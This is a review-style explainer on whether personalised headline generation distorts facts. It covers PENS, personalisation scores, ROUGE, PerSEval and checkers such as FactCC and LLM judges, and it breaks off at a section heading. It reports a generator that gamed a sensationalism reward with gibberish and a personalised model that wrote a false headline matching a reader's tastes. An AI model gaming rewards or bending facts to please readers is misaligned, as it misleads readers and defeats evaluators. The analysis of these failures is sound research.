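# Personalised text generation and factual accuracy: does writing to please the reader distort the facts?

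## What is personalised text generation, and what would it mean for it to distort the facts?

Personalised text generation is the automatic writing of text using data about the individual reader as well as the source material or question. A news site can show two people different headlines for the same article, a shop can explain a recommendation by referring to a customer's past purchases, and a chatbot can fit its answers to what it has stored about a user. Developers usually judge such systems by how well the text suits the reader, and less often by whether it is still true, which leaves room for text to become more appealing but less accurate. Headlines are a good place to start because each has a single source, the article underneath, and anyone can compare the two.

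*Fact-Preserved Personalized News Headline Generation* (2025) gives a small example of this. On 13 June 2019, the English golfer Justin Rose shot 65 in the first round of the U.S. Open at Pebble Beach, California. The source article, a Golf Digest report by Myers (2019), said that Rose had tied a record held by Tiger Woods, who was playing alongside him. Woods had shot 65 in the first round in 2000, and nobody had gone lower in a U.S. Open on that course. The reader in the example had clicked on three headlines about Woods.

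| | |
|---|---|
| Article | Rose's opening 65 equals the lowest U.S. Open round at Pebble Beach, which Woods shot in 2000 |
| Reader's clicks | "US Open: Tiger Woods finishes strong at Pebble Beach"; a story on Woods's best U.S. Open score in ten years; a "Tiger Tracker" on Woods's second-round 72 |
| Headline by a human annotator | "Justin Rose tied Woods' score of 65", followed by the name of the tournament and the course |
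| Headline by PENS-NAML (personalised) | "Tiger Woods first round score U.S. Open" |
| Headline by BART (not personalised) | "Rose take the lead, ties Tiger' Pebble Beach record" |
| Headline by FPG-GRU (personalised, with safeguards) | "Justin Rose ties Tiger Woods' U.S. Open record", followed by the opening score of 65 and the course |

PENS-NAML uses the reader's clicks. BART, a general-purpose language model, has no information about the reader. FPG-GRU, the paper's own system, adds the clicks to BART, along with extra training intended to keep the output factually accurate.

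The paper treats the PENS-NAML headline as a factual error, with Woods's name where Rose's belonged. That seems fair, although the fragment has no verb or number, so the falsehood lies in what a reader would infer from it. Someone who saw it the next morning would expect to learn what Woods had scored. He had scored 70 (Associated Press, 2019), but the article is about Rose's 65. Every word of the fragment occurs in a single sentence of the article, which compares Rose's round with Woods's from 2000, but the fragment omits Rose and the year. It also closely resembles the headlines this reader clicks on, and that resemblance raises a headline's personalisation score, the usual measure of how well it fits its reader.

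BART's headline has two grammatical errors but is factually correct. Rose did take the lead, by one shot, and Australian Golf Digest (2019) ran an edited copy of the article under a similar headline. FPG-GRU's headline gives Woods's full name and keeps Rose as the one who did something, but it is a little less precise than BART's about the record. The record of 65 was for U.S. Opens at Pebble Beach, since Johnny Miller had shot 63 in the 1973 U.S. Open at Oakmont. A hurried reader of "Tiger Woods' U.S. Open record" could miss that distinction.

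One example doesn't prove much. PENS-NAML also lacked the large-scale pre-training behind the other two systems, and a weak language model will make mistakes with or without a reader profile. The example is useful mainly because it is small enough to examine in detail.

### How a headline generator takes account of its reader

*PENS* (Ao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gave personalised headline generation its standard form. A program takes a reader's click history (the headlines they have clicked on before) and the body of a new article, and writes a headline for that article and that reader. The program is not given the article's original headline. News recommendation, by contrast, does not change the wording. A program estimates how likely a reader is to click on an article, and the site uses the estimate to choose what to display.

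Most of the early systems use an encoder-decoder design. The encoder converts each word of the article into a list of numbers that represents the word and its context. The decoder then produces the headline one word at a time. At each step, it gives every word in the article an attention weight, which is larger for words that are more relevant to the next choice. The weights add up to one, and the decoder uses them to take a weighted average of the encoder's lists. From this average and the headline so far, it computes a probability for every word in a fixed vocabulary.

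A fixed vocabulary is a poor fit for news, which is full of unusual names. It may well have no entry for Xander Schauffele, who finished that day one shot behind Rose. Ao and colleagues therefore gave their decoder a pointer, a mechanism for copying words straight from the article. At each step the program computes a number *p* between 0 and 1, which sets the balance between composing and copying:

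P(word) = *p* × P(word from the vocabulary) + (1 − *p*) × (total attention on that word in the article)

Suppose, as an invented example, that *p* is 0.6, the vocabulary gives "Woods" a probability of 0.01, and half of the attention falls on places where the article mentions Woods. The probability that the next word is "Woods" is then 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.5, or about 0.21, nearly all of it from copying. The pointer helps with names and numbers because it copies them exactly from the article, but it doesn't guarantee that the summary will attach a copied name to the right action.

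The personalisation comes from a user embedding, a list of numbers that is computed from the reader's click history and represents their interests. Ao and colleagues took this technique from recommendation systems. They first trained a network to predict clicks. It multiplied each of the user's numbers by the matching number for an article and added up the results, so that a high total meant a likely click. They then froze the network and fed its user embeddings to the headline generator. An embedding made this way contains whatever helps to predict clicks, but no information about the article that needs a headline.

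The embedding can enter at three points. It can set the decoder's starting state, before the first word. It can shift the attention weights, on the assumption that different readers care about different passages. Or it can shift *p*, the balance between composing and copying. Ao and colleagues tried all three with six recommendation systems. In five of the six, shifting the attention weights produced the headlines that shared the most words with human-written ones. The best of the six was NAML, the system used for the Woods headline.

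The last stage of training was reinforcement learning, in which a program generates headlines, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce the kind that score well. The score averaged three measures: how well the headline matched the user embedding, how fluent it was, and how much its words overlapped with the best-matching sentences of the article. The overlap was a proxy for factual consistency, but it probably could not have caught the Woods headline, because all of that headline's words came from one sentence.

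### What counts as distorting the facts

Complaints about misleading headlines run together at least three faults, and personalisation could plausibly affect each of them differently.

The plainest way to distort the facts is to state something false. In *Clickbait?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) printed the output of several Chinese headline generators for a story about a Nikon camera. A television programme had reported that the camera left black spots on photographs, Nikon had blamed smog, and the Shanghai commerce authority had gone to the company's office to investigate. One headline, in translation, described the camera as "reported to have smog" and Nikon as starting the investigation. Both claims are false, although the camera, smog, Nikon and an investigation all appear in the story.

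A headline can also be true and still misstate the article's main point. Myers mentioned in passing that Woods finished under par despite a bad day with the irons. The article would fully support the headline "Woods under par despite poor iron play", and it would suit the Woods reader, but that reader wouldn't learn from it that the story was about Rose equalling a record.

This fault is much harder to judge than a false statement, since the purpose of fitting a headline to a reader is to choose what to stress. One example in *PENS* is an article that Microsoft News ran as "Venezuelans rush to Peru before new requirements take effect". One reader's clicks included football stories about Peru and Venezuela, and the personalised headline opened with Peru and its stricter entry requirements. Another reader had clicked on stories about refugees and got "Stricter entry requirements on Venezuelan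 migrants and refugees", with no mention of Peru. Both headlines move the stress from the rush to the rules, which seems a reasonable way to present the story. The headlines that the two readers wrote themselves differed more, as one kept to the new requirements and the rush, while the other focused on the danger and discrimination that the migrants faced. The machine-written headlines have at most a small fault of timing, because the first presents Peru's requirements as already in force, while in the original headline they are still to come.

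The last fault is withholding the point altogether. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, a plain summarising model given an article on smart watches wrote that smart watches will start to have smartphone features. The version they had trained to be sensational wrote "What you should know about smart watches!", which contains no falsehood but from which readers learn nothing without clicking.

Researchers call a text faithful, or factually consistent, if the source supports everything in it. Only the false statement fails that test. The headline about Woods's irons passes, and the smart-watch teaser passes almost automatically because it contains so little to check. A headline that most editors would call misleading can therefore score well on FactCC, a classifier trained to judge whether a sentence is consistent with a source document.

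Faithfulness is also different from factual accuracy, which is whether a statement is true. "Woods opens with a 70" would have been accurate on the evening of 13 June, but unfaithful as a headline for Myers's article, which says that Woods's score that day was under par but doesn't give the number. When a source is wrong, a faithful headline repeats the mistake and is therefore inaccurate. For headlines and summaries, faithfulness is usually the thing to measure. A chatbot answering a general question often has no single source to be faithful to, so its answer has to be judged on factual accuracy.

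The word "hallucination" can refer to a mismatch with the reader as well as with the source. Liu and Lian (2025), in *Improved Personalized Headline Generation via Denoising Fake Interests from Implicit Feedback*, argue that stray clicks in a reader's history may lead to "hallucinated headlines that deviate from genuine user preferences". They therefore filter out clicks that the reader abandoned quickly or made in an abnormal burst. In their sense, a headline that caters to an interest the reader does not have is a hallucination, even if it is entirely true to its article. The Woods headline, by contrast, matched the reader's real interests but was false.

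### From sensational headlines to personal ones

Personalised headlines grew out of an effort to make machine-written headlines more attractive to everybody. Until about 2019, most researchers treated a headline as a very short summary. Xu and colleagues objected that this ignored what headlines are for. They cited a New York Times comparison in which "$2 Billion Worth of Free Media for Trump" drew almost three times as many readers as "Measuring Trump's Media Dominance".

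For their own system, Xu and colleagues first trained a program to score sensationalism. It learned to distinguish between headlines from the Chinese site Tencent News that had attracted many comments and headlines generated by a summarising model. On a test of 100 headlines, the scorer agreed with human judges 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Xu and colleagues then used the score as the reward in reinforcement learning. A generator trained only to maximise that reward produced gibberish. One output, translated as "Ten design principles for wearable devices, this message message pity introduction", scored 0.99996 out of 1. To prevent this, they also trained the generator to imitate real headlines, giving imitation more weight when the real headline was already sensational.

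The mixture made headlines more sensational, as intended. Annotators judged headlines for 50 articles without knowing where each had come from. They called the new system's headlines sensational 60.8% of the time, compared with 42.6% for the plain summariser's and 57.8% for those written by people. They also judged fluency, but not whether the headlines were true. The only automatic check was word overlap with the original headline. Xu and colleagues ended by saying that the work raised ethical questions, which they left for others.

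In *Attractive or Faithful?*, Song, Shuai and colleagues (2020) also trained a generator with a reward for popularity, which they estimated from comment counts, but their stated aim was a headline that caught the eye and preserved the nature of the article. Their check on faithfulness was weak, since the measure was again word overlap.

Both systems wrote one headline for all readers, so they had to aim at whatever attracts people in general. Ao and colleagues wrote that over-decorated headlines had given clickbait a bad name. They proposed personalisation as a way to catch a reader's curiosity without producing more of it. If a reader's interests are already known, the headline can feature the part of the article that touches on them, with less need to exaggerate. The idea is attractive but depends on the article having such a part. *Fact-Preserved Personalized News Headline Generation*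 describes articles with no facts to match the reader's clicks as especially difficult. Even when an article has such a part, the headline can be wrong, as PENS-NAML's was when it wrote about the golf article for a Woods reader.

To make the idea testable, Ao and colleagues released PENS, a dataset drawn from Microsoft News between 14 June and 12 July 2019. It has 113,762 articles in 15 categories, averaging about 550 words each. The training part consists of 500,000 impressions from 445,765 users. Each impression records which articles the site displayed on one visit and which of them the user clicked. Editors wrote the headlines in these records, and none was written for a particular person.

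To supply those for the test part, Ao and colleagues recruited 103 native English speakers, all college students. Each student looked through 1,000 headlines and marked at least 50 that interested them, which served as their click history. (This is presumably why the Woods reader's "history" includes a headline about the second round, which took place after the article appeared.) Each student then read the bodies of 200 other articles, with the original headlines hidden, and wrote the headlines they would have preferred. On average four people worked on each article, so their preferred wordings can be compared. Professional editors checked the resulting headlines, more than 20,000 in all, and removed any that had the facts wrong, contradicted the article, or were much too short or too long.

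PENS became the usual testbed for personalised headlines. Liu and Lian extended it in 2025 with DT-PENS, which covers 1,000 users and nearly 10,000 annotated headlines, and adds the time readers spent on each article. PENS is a limited picture of real readers, because college students marking a list are not quite the same as people clicking through the news, and a headline that someone writes on request may not be the one that person would click. But its test headlines are a very good standard for factual accuracy, since editors checked them. The machine-written headlines in the original experiments were not checked this way. Ao and colleagues compared them with the human ones by counting shared words, and left improving personalisation "while keeping factualness" to future work, which they expected would make the methods fit for practical use.

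## How is a text's appeal to its reader scored?

The most direct sign that a headline appeals to someone is that they click on it. Measuring this requires a live news site, so most researchers estimate appeal by comparing the headline with something they already have, such as the reader's past clicks, a model of the reader, or a headline the reader wrote. A false headline can score well on several of these comparisons, as the golf example shows.

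### Counting clicks

Click-through rate is the number of clicks on a headline divided by the number of times the site displays it. If a site shows a headline 1,000 times and 30 people click, the rate is 3%. To compare two headline generators, the site would run an A/B test, assigning visitors at random to one generator or the other and comparing the rates. Detecting a small difference, such as 3% versus 3.3%, takes more than 50,000 displays for each generator by the usual statistical standards. Ao and colleagues thought it infeasible to run such a test for every new model, so they built PENS to let researchers compare systems without one.

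Click-through rate is the only measure in this section that records what readers do when they meet a headline in ordinary use. But readers click before they read the article, so a click on "Tiger Woods first round score U.S. Open" counts the same whether the reader is pleased or annoyed to find an article about Justin Rose. The time a reader spends on the article helps a little to distinguish the two. Liu and Lian picked a Microsoft News user at random and found that 28% of that person's clicks led to visits of under ten seconds, which they suggest could be due to misclicks and misleading headlines. They also note that big news events draw clicks from people with no lasting interest in the subject. A click history is therefore a noisy record of what someone likes, which matters for every measure based on one.

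### Resemblance to past clicks

The personalisation score, P_C, comes from *Fact-Preserved Personalized News Headline Generation*. It is the cosine similarity between a generated headline and the headlines in the reader's click history. A program first turns each headline into a vector (a list of numbers). It then multiplies two vectors number by number, adds up the results, and divides by the lengths of both vectors. For vectors without negative numbers, the answer runs from 0, for headlines with nothing in common, to 1, for vectors that point in the same direction. With *y* for the generated headline and *c* for a clicked one, the two versions of the score are:

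P_C (average) = the mean of cosine(*c*, *y*) over all the clicked headlines

P_C (maximum) = the largest cosine(*c*, *y*) for any clicked headline

A headline's average similarity to a reader's past clicks is high when it resembles the history as a whole, and its maximum similarity is high when it closely resembles at least one past click. If someone reads about both golf and cooking, a golf headline can have a low average and a high maximum, so the maximum seems fairer to people with varied interests.

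The paper doesn't state which vectors it compares, so the following calculation is only an illustration. It treats each headline as a set of words, which gives the cosine a simple form:

cosine = number of shared words ÷ √(words in one headline × words in the other)

PENS-NAML's false headline has seven words, counting "U.S." as one. The reader's first click, "US Open: Tiger Woods finishes strong at Pebble Beach", has nine. They share "Tiger", "Woods", "US" and "Open", so the cosine is 4 ÷ √(7 × 9), or 0.50. The table gives the results for the other headlines and clicks. The second click is the story on Woods's best U.S. Open score in ten years, and the third is the "Tiger Tracker".

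| Headline | First click | Second click | Third click | P_C (average) | P_C (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PENS-NAML (false) | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| BART (correct) | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| FPG-GRU (correct) | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Human annotator (correct) | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.53 |

The false headline has the highest average by a clear margin, ahead even of the human-written one. It is short, and most of its words are ones this reader has clicked on before. The correct headlines have to mention Rose and his record, which do not appear in the reader's history, and each word about them lowers the cosine.

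On the maximum, FPG-GRU's headline scores slightly higher than the false one, 0.62 to 0.60. This lead depends on the phrase "at Pebble Beach", which also occurs in the first click. If the word "at" is not counted, the false headline scores higher on the maximum too, 0.60 to 0.59.

A more basic weakness is that the formula does not include the article, so repeating a reader's past topics raises P_C whatever the article is about. The four words "Tiger Woods U.S. Open" would have an average of 0.61 and a maximum of 0.67, higher than any headline in the table, even above an article about tax.

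Real scores are much lower than these. In the paper's experiments, the averages run from about 2.7 to 3.9 and the maxima from about 16 to 23, presumably as percentages. A real test history has at least 50 headlines on many subjects, and most have little to do with any given article. When introducing P_C, the paper states that the field lacks a valid metric for personalisation.

### Predicted clicks

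Other scores come from models that predict clicks. In PENS, part of the training reward was the dot product of the user embedding *u* and a vector *h* that represents the generated headline:

match = *u*₁*h*₁ + *u*₂*h*₂ + … + *u*ₙ*h*ₙ

This score is a cosine without the division by length, so it depends on the length of a headline's vector as well as its direction. If a user's embedding is (2, 1), a headline at (1, 1) scores 3 and a headline at (3, 3) scores 9, although both have the same cosine with the user. As in click prediction, a high score should mean that the user is likely to click, but Ao and colleagues wrote only that the score "might imply a matching degree of personalization".

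The score can't be more accurate than the click model that produces it. Ao and colleagues tested six such models on the last week or so of their data. Given one article a reader had clicked and one the reader had passed over, the models scored the clicked article higher 62% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for ranking a page of news but is weak evidence about any single headline. A generator can also learn to raise a reward without writing better headlines, as Xu and colleagues' gibberish showed. Ao and colleagues sensibly used a different measure for their final comparison of headlines.

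It is safer to take the prediction from a model that had no part in training the generator. Cai, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Generating User-Engaging News Headlines*, trained a separate news recommender on MIND, a Microsoft dataset of news articles and clicks. Their recommender takes a reading history and a headline, and returns a number for how strongly it would recommend the article:

recommendation score = *f*(reading history, headline)

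Here *f* is the whole trained network. The score has no fixed scale. In one experiment it fell from about 4.5 for users with a single interest to about 1.8 for users with thirty, so it is useful only for ranking headlines written for the same set of users.

Both predictors are limited by their training data. A published article normally has one headline, so the clicks show which articles people chose, but not how the same article would have done under another headline. A model trained on such clicks learns mostly about topics. When researchers use it to compare two headlines for one article, it may give the higher score to the one that names a topic the reader likes, even if the article is about something else.

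Cai and colleagues also used a measure with a more obvious problem. Their system picks out about ten "signature phrases" from an article, such as "Upper East Side", chooses the one that best fits the reader's history, and writes a headline around it. They then scored the headline by its similarity to the reader's signature phrases, so in effect they tested whether the system had written about the phrase it was given. One of their two similarity scores also used the same pretrained text encoder that they had adapted to choose the phrases.

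The users were synthetic as well. Cai and colleagues gave each one between one and five randomly chosen phrases (such as "Stanford University", "Diabetes" and "Boeing") and a reading history of about 15 articles containing them. They also made sure that every test article contained one of the user's phrases. A high score shows that the system can find the assigned interest and mention it, but no reader contributed to the score.

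The recommender's scores give some reason to doubt that phrase similarity measures appeal. On Gigaword, one of the study's two news collections, the best personalised version had the highest phrase similarity of all the systems, but its recommendation score was 3.46, slightly below the 3.53 for a generator given no information about the user.

### The headline a reader would have written

PENS offers firmer ground, because its test readers wrote down the headlines they would have preferred. Researchers usually compare a generated headline with the reader's own by ROUGE, a family of word-overlap scores:

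precision = shared words ÷ words in the generated headline

recall = shared words ÷ words in the reader's headline

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

ROUGE-1 counts the single words that both headlines share, and ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L measures the length of the longest sequence of words that both headlines contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. All three are high when the system chooses the same words as the reader, so the scores reflect both what the reader wanted stressed and how they happened to phrase it.

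In the golf example, the annotator's headline has 14 words. The false headline has seven, five of which are in the annotator's, so its precision is 5/7, its recall is 5/14 and its ROUGE-1 score is 0.48. FPG-GRU's headline shares nine words with the annotator's and scores 0.64, which rightly puts it first. But BART's correct headline shares only "Rose", "Pebble" and "Beach" and scores 0.26, far below the false one, partly because it has "ties" where the annotator wrote "tied".

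A high score does not necessarily mean that the headline is personal. In *PerSEval*, Dasgupta, Chander and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice and Bob reading the same war report, Alice for the distress of civilians and Bob for the fighting. The same summary would have perfect recall for both if it covered everything either of them wanted, but each would have to read past the other's half. *Fact-Preserved Personalized News Headline Generation* classes ROUGE as a measure of coverage, which only partly reflects personalisation.

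Overlap also doesn't track human judgement very closely. *Action-On-Item Preference Flow* (2026) compares its system, PerTIDE, with the general-purpose language model DeepSeek-32B on a variant of ROUGE that also counts pairs of words a little way apart. PerTIDE scored 41.3 and DeepSeek-32B 29.4. When people rated how similar the headlines were to the readers' own on a six-point scale, PerTIDE averaged 3.21 and DeepSeek-32B 3.12. Of two older systems, the one with more overlap got the lower rating. The paper adds that none of these measures directly establishes whether a headline is factually consistent or how useful it is to its reader.

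Researchers still rely on ROUGE. *Heirloom* (2026), on carrying a phone's personalisation over from one language model to the next, scores news headlines by ROUGE-L against "the user's own headline". The task is to write the headline that a particular user would write, so a high score means that the system writes like that user, which is not quite the same as writing what the user would want to read.

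In DT-PENS, Liu and Lian's extension of PENS, the reference headlines reflect the reader's preferences less directly than in the original. Its 1,000 users are anonymous people from the Microsoft News records, so nobody could ask them for headlines. Liu and Lian had several language models, including GPT-4o and o1-mini, write them instead. The models received each user's clicked headlines, the time spent on each article, the headlines the user had passed over and some human-written examples from PENS, and produced more than 40,000 candidates. Another language model scored these from 0 to 5, and Liu and Lian replaced any that scored below 2. They also filtered the candidates by length and by similarity to the article. Human annotators then reviewed the remaining candidates and chose, for each test case, the headline that best reflected the user's history. At least three people checked each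 candidate, and two-thirds of them had to approve it.

None of the 9,823 resulting reference headlines was written or approved by its intended reader. A high ROUGE score on DT-PENS means that a headline resembles one that a language model guessed the reader would like and that strangers found plausible. Systems built on similar language models may also have an advantage because they tend to phrase things similarly. However, DT-PENS covers about ten times as many users as the PENS test set, and their clicks come from ordinary browsing.

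### Whether the text changes with the reader

Since one good headline for everybody can score well on ROUGE, some researchers measure how much a system's output varies between readers. Vansh and colleagues proposed the first such measure, EGISES, in 2023. For one article and two readers, it starts from two distances. *X* is the distance between the headlines that the two readers wrote, and *Y* is the distance between the headlines that the system generated for them. Dasgupta and colleagues give the core of the calculation as:

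DEGRESS = the average of (smaller of *X* and *Y*) ÷ (larger of *X* and *Y*)

EGISES = 1 − DEGRESS

The average runs over pairs of readers and then over articles. The full formula also weights each distance by how it compares with the headline's distance from the article. DEGRESS stands for "degree of responsiveness". Higher scores are better for DEGRESS, and lower scores are better for EGISES. Suppose, ignoring the weights, that two readers' own headlines are 0.6 apart. If the system's headlines for them are 0.3 apart, the ratio is 0.5. If the system gives both readers the same headline, the ratio is 0. Exaggerating the difference also lowers the DEGRESS score. If the system's headlines are 0.9 apart, the ratio is 0.67.

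EGISES is incomplete because it never compares the headline generated for a reader with the one that reader wrote. Dasgupta and colleagues imagine a system that gives Alice a summary about the Israeli prime minister and Bob one about protests against the war. The two summaries may differ by exactly the right amount even though neither reader wanted the one they got. They prove the point geometrically, treating the article as a fixed centre with the headlines placed around it. Rotating all the generated headlines about the centre leaves their distances from one another and from the article unchanged, so EGISES stays the same, but the rotation can move each headline far from the one its reader wrote.

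PerSEval, their remedy, multiplies DEGRESS by a factor between 0 and 1:

PerSEval = DEGRESS × penalty factor

The factor depends on the sum of two penalties. One grows with the distance between the system's best headline for an article and the matching reader's own. The other grows as a particular headline falls behind that best one. With the settings that the paper recommends, the factor is:

penalty factor = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + 1000 × *e*^(−50 × total penalty))

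This is close to 1 when there is no penalty, but falls to 0.5 when the penalties total 0.14 and to about 0.04 when they total 0.2. As printed, the formula is very severe. A headline that is average for its system gets about 0.69 from the second penalty alone, which reduces its score almost to zero even if the system's average is good. This may help explain why the five PENS systems in the study all scored below 0.1.

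Dasgupta and colleagues call the quantity behind these penalties "accuracy", by which they mean closeness to the reader's own headline. It reflects whether a headline is true only to the extent that the reader's headline is true. When ROUGE is used to measure the distance, a false headline can again count as more "accurate" than a correct one, as in the golf example.

PerSEval picks up something that word overlap misses. Chatterjee, Golhar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Is Lost*, developed a way to recover information about a reader that is lost when a system compresses a long click history into one vector. For generated headlines, the method raised PerSEval scores by up to 25%, while ROUGE, which measures word overlap, hardly changed. It is less clear whether readers would notice the difference. To validate PerSEval, Dasgupta and colleagues asked 169 students to rate the similarity of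 pairs of summaries, and found a correlation of 0.73 between PerSEval and a version of it built from those ratings. But the students judged how alike the summaries were, not how much they wanted to read them, and the penalties in the "human" version still came from automatic scores.

### Asking people

Human ratings avoid much of this machinery, but raters have to be asked the right question. Cai and colleagues recruited 16 friends, who each chose about 20 headlines that interested them and then rated new headlines for 12 articles. For fit with the user, the top mark went to a headline that "is related to user's interest", which is a question about topic. A golf fan could truthfully give the Woods headline full marks, and only a separate rating of whether the headline was appropriate for the article would reveal the error.

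Liu and Lian asked about appeal more directly. Five graduate students each picked 100 articles as a reading history, then ranked headlines from four systems for 20 new articles on fluency, consistency and attractiveness. The rankings reflect the real preferences of the readers concerned, which is a considerable strength, but five students is a very small sample.

Larger studies often use outside raters, who have to guess what somebody else would like. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) calls this an inferential gap. The gap also affects automatic scores, because researchers choose between them by checking which agree best with human ratings. *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (2026) ran this check on 32 metrics for text rewritten in a particular person's style, in ten languages. No metric did well throughout, and the results depended partly on how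 much the raters agreed.

A language model can also replace the rater. *PREF* (2025) describes a method that needs no reference headline. It first lists qualities to check for any reader, including truthfulness and coherence, then reweights or reorders them using the particular reader's profile, past conversations and stated preferences. This has the advantage of scoring truth and appeal together. But if the weights follow the reader's preferences, truthfulness could count for less when the reader cares little about it.

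## How is faithfulness scored, and can the scores be trusted?

Checking a headline's faithfulness requires comparing it with the article, whereas a program can score how well it fits the reader without the article. The most reliable check is for a person to read the article and then the headline. This is slow, since PENS alone has more than 20,000 test headlines and researchers want to compare many systems, so most researchers use an automatic checker, usually FactCC for personalised headlines.

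### How FactCC works

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, wanted a classifier that could find errors in machine-written summaries, but nobody had a large collection of summaries with the errors marked. They made their own training examples from CNN and Daily Mail articles:

1. They picked a sentence at random from an article. The article obviously supports its own sentence, so they labelled it consistent.
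2. They ran the sentence through translation software into another language, such as French or Chinese, and back into English. This changes the wording but should keep the meaning, so they labelled the result consistent too.
3. They corrupted these sentences by rule and labelled the results inconsistent. The rules replaced a name or a number with another from the same article, swapped one pronoun for another, or added or removed a "not". In one example, a debt of $12.6 million became $3.45 million.
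4. They repeated or deleted a few words at random, so that the classifier would learn to tolerate clumsy grammar.

This gave them about a million examples, half of them consistent. They used these to fine-tune BERT, a language model from Google. The finished classifier takes an article and a sentence and labels the sentence "consistent" or "inconsistent" with the article. A headline generator's FactCC score is the percentage of its headlines labelled "consistent".

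The rules imitate the most common errors Kryściński and colleagues had seen in real summaries, which involved wrong names, numbers and pronouns. One summary read "Angela Moore was back home resting and enjoying time with his grandchildren". Moore was a publicist, and the person at home was the blues guitarist B.B. King. A version of FactCC correctly labelled the sentence inconsistent. The Woods headline has much the same fault.

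To test the classifier, Kryściński and colleagues labelled 503 sentences from real summarising systems by hand. They measured balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of faithful texts accepted + share of unfaithful texts caught) ÷ 2

FactCC scored 74%, compared with 50% for guessing or accepting everything. Most of its mistakes involved breaches of common sense, which people spot easily but are hard to generate with rules. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), a survey, treats this as a limit of the method, because no set of rules can imitate every kind of error. Another survey, *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022), adds that FactCC misjudges summaries that reword their source heavily.

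Headlines are harder for FactCC to score than the full sentences it was trained on, because they often drop verbs and words like "the". Long articles are also a problem, since BERT takes at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time and PENS articles average about 550 words. The sample code that THEATLAS supplies with *FactCC PENS*, a version of the classifier tuned for headlines, cuts off the rest. If a true headline is about something in the last few paragraphs, the text that supports it may therefore be missing from what the classifier checks. This may affect personalised headlines more than others, since the detail that interests a particular reader could be anywhere in the article.

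### Human-written headlines often fail

Cai and colleagues ran FactCC on headlines from two news collections, Newsroom and Gigaword. They also measured how many of each headline's words came from the article.

| Headlines | Words from the article (Newsroom) | Pass FactCC (Newsroom) | Words from the article (Gigaword) | Pass FactCC (Gigaword) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, by journalists | 74.9% | 68.2% | 71.6% | 68.4% |
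| BART, not personalised | 82.8% | 63.9% | 79.7% | 63.6% |
| PENS-NRMS, personalised | 98.2% | 49.8% | 99.9% | 52.4% |

Nearly a third of the journalists' headlines failed the FactCC check, but it is hard to believe that so many were false. Cai and colleagues point to the journalists' freer wording, which fits FactCC's known weakness. The length limit may also have contributed. They cut every article to 512 tokens before giving it to a generator, so the machine-written headlines could draw only on the opening, while the journalists knew the whole story.

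Journalists also know things that the article leaves out. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) found that when people add outside information to a summary, they more often do so deliberately, to give context, while language models more often make it up. Checking a summary only against its source therefore penalises people more than it should. In the paper's tests with four checkers that consult outside sources, human-written summaries scored on average 0.04 to 0.13 higher than machine-written ones.

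The result for PENS-NRMS, an early personalised system from Ao and colleagues, is more convincing. FactCC tends to favour text that stays close to the article's wording, yet about half of these headlines failed even though almost all their words came from the article. Evidently, a headline can copy an article's words and still misstate who did what. A copied name in the wrong place is also the sort of error that FactCC was trained to detect. However, some of the failures may be due to garbled grammar, and the system was trained on a different news collection, so the result shows that this generator did badly but not that personalisation was the cause.

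None of these percentages directly estimates how many headlines are faithful. Suppose, for illustration, that FactCC accepts 74% of faithful headlines and 26% of unfaithful ones, in line with its test result. A pass rate of 49.8% would then mean that about half of the headlines were faithful, and a pass rate of 68.2% that about 88% were. The true gap between PENS-NRMS and the journalists could be twice as wide as the gap in their pass rates.

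### Other kinds of checker

An entailment model takes two texts and predicts whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers trained these models on pairs of short sentences long before applying them to summaries. SummaC, a well-known example, compares every sentence of a summary with every sentence of the source and combines the results. This suits a headline that restates one sentence, but it works less well when the support is spread across the source, as when one paragraph gives Rose's score and another explains whose record it equals. Entailment training also didn't transfer well to summaries at first. In the FactCC study, a BERT model trained on a standard entailment dataset scored 52% on real summaries, barely better than guessing.

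A question-answering check turns the headline into questions and looks for the answers in the article. For the headline in which Nikon starts an investigation, a program might generate "Who started the investigation?" It would get "Nikon" from the headline and "the Shanghai commerce authority" from the article, and lower the score because the answers differ. The method is appealing because it checks who did what, but each step can fail. The program may write a poor question, find the wrong answer or fail to recognise that two answers mean the same thing.

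Statement-by-statement checking splits a text into small claims and tests each one. FPG-GRU's headline, "Justin Rose ties Tiger Woods' U.S. Open record", makes at least two claims, that Woods held a U.S. Open record and that Rose equalled it. Separating them makes it easier to notice that the record was only for U.S. Opens at Pebble Beach. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports several studies in which automatic checkers agreed better with human judges when they checked single facts.

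A general-purpose language model can check faithfulness at any of these levels. A researcher gives it the article and the generated text, and asks for a label or a score. This method needs no special training data and handles rewording better than FactCC does.

*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) stress-tests all these approaches except statement-by-statement checking. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict human labels from surface features such as word overlap. Every checker did worse on the summaries that this classifier got wrong, so their good results depend partly on easy cases. The researchers also took summaries with known errors and compared each checker's scores before and after a human corrected them. Scores from QuestEval, the question-answering checker, did not meaningfully improve. Scores from several other checkers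 rose as much or more when the researchers left the error in place and added a random true sentence from the source. Adding empty stock phrases also raised some scores.

GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, was the most reliable checker in these tests, but it sometimes relied on its training data instead of the article. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it articles altered to contradict well-known facts, along with two summaries, one that matched the altered article and one that was factually true. It preferred the second, unsupported summary in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the article was accurate. The effect is small, but it matters for news, which largely reports things that have changed since the judge was trained. For example, a model trained before June 2019 would have learned that Woods alone held the Pebble Beach record.

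### How often the checkers agree with people

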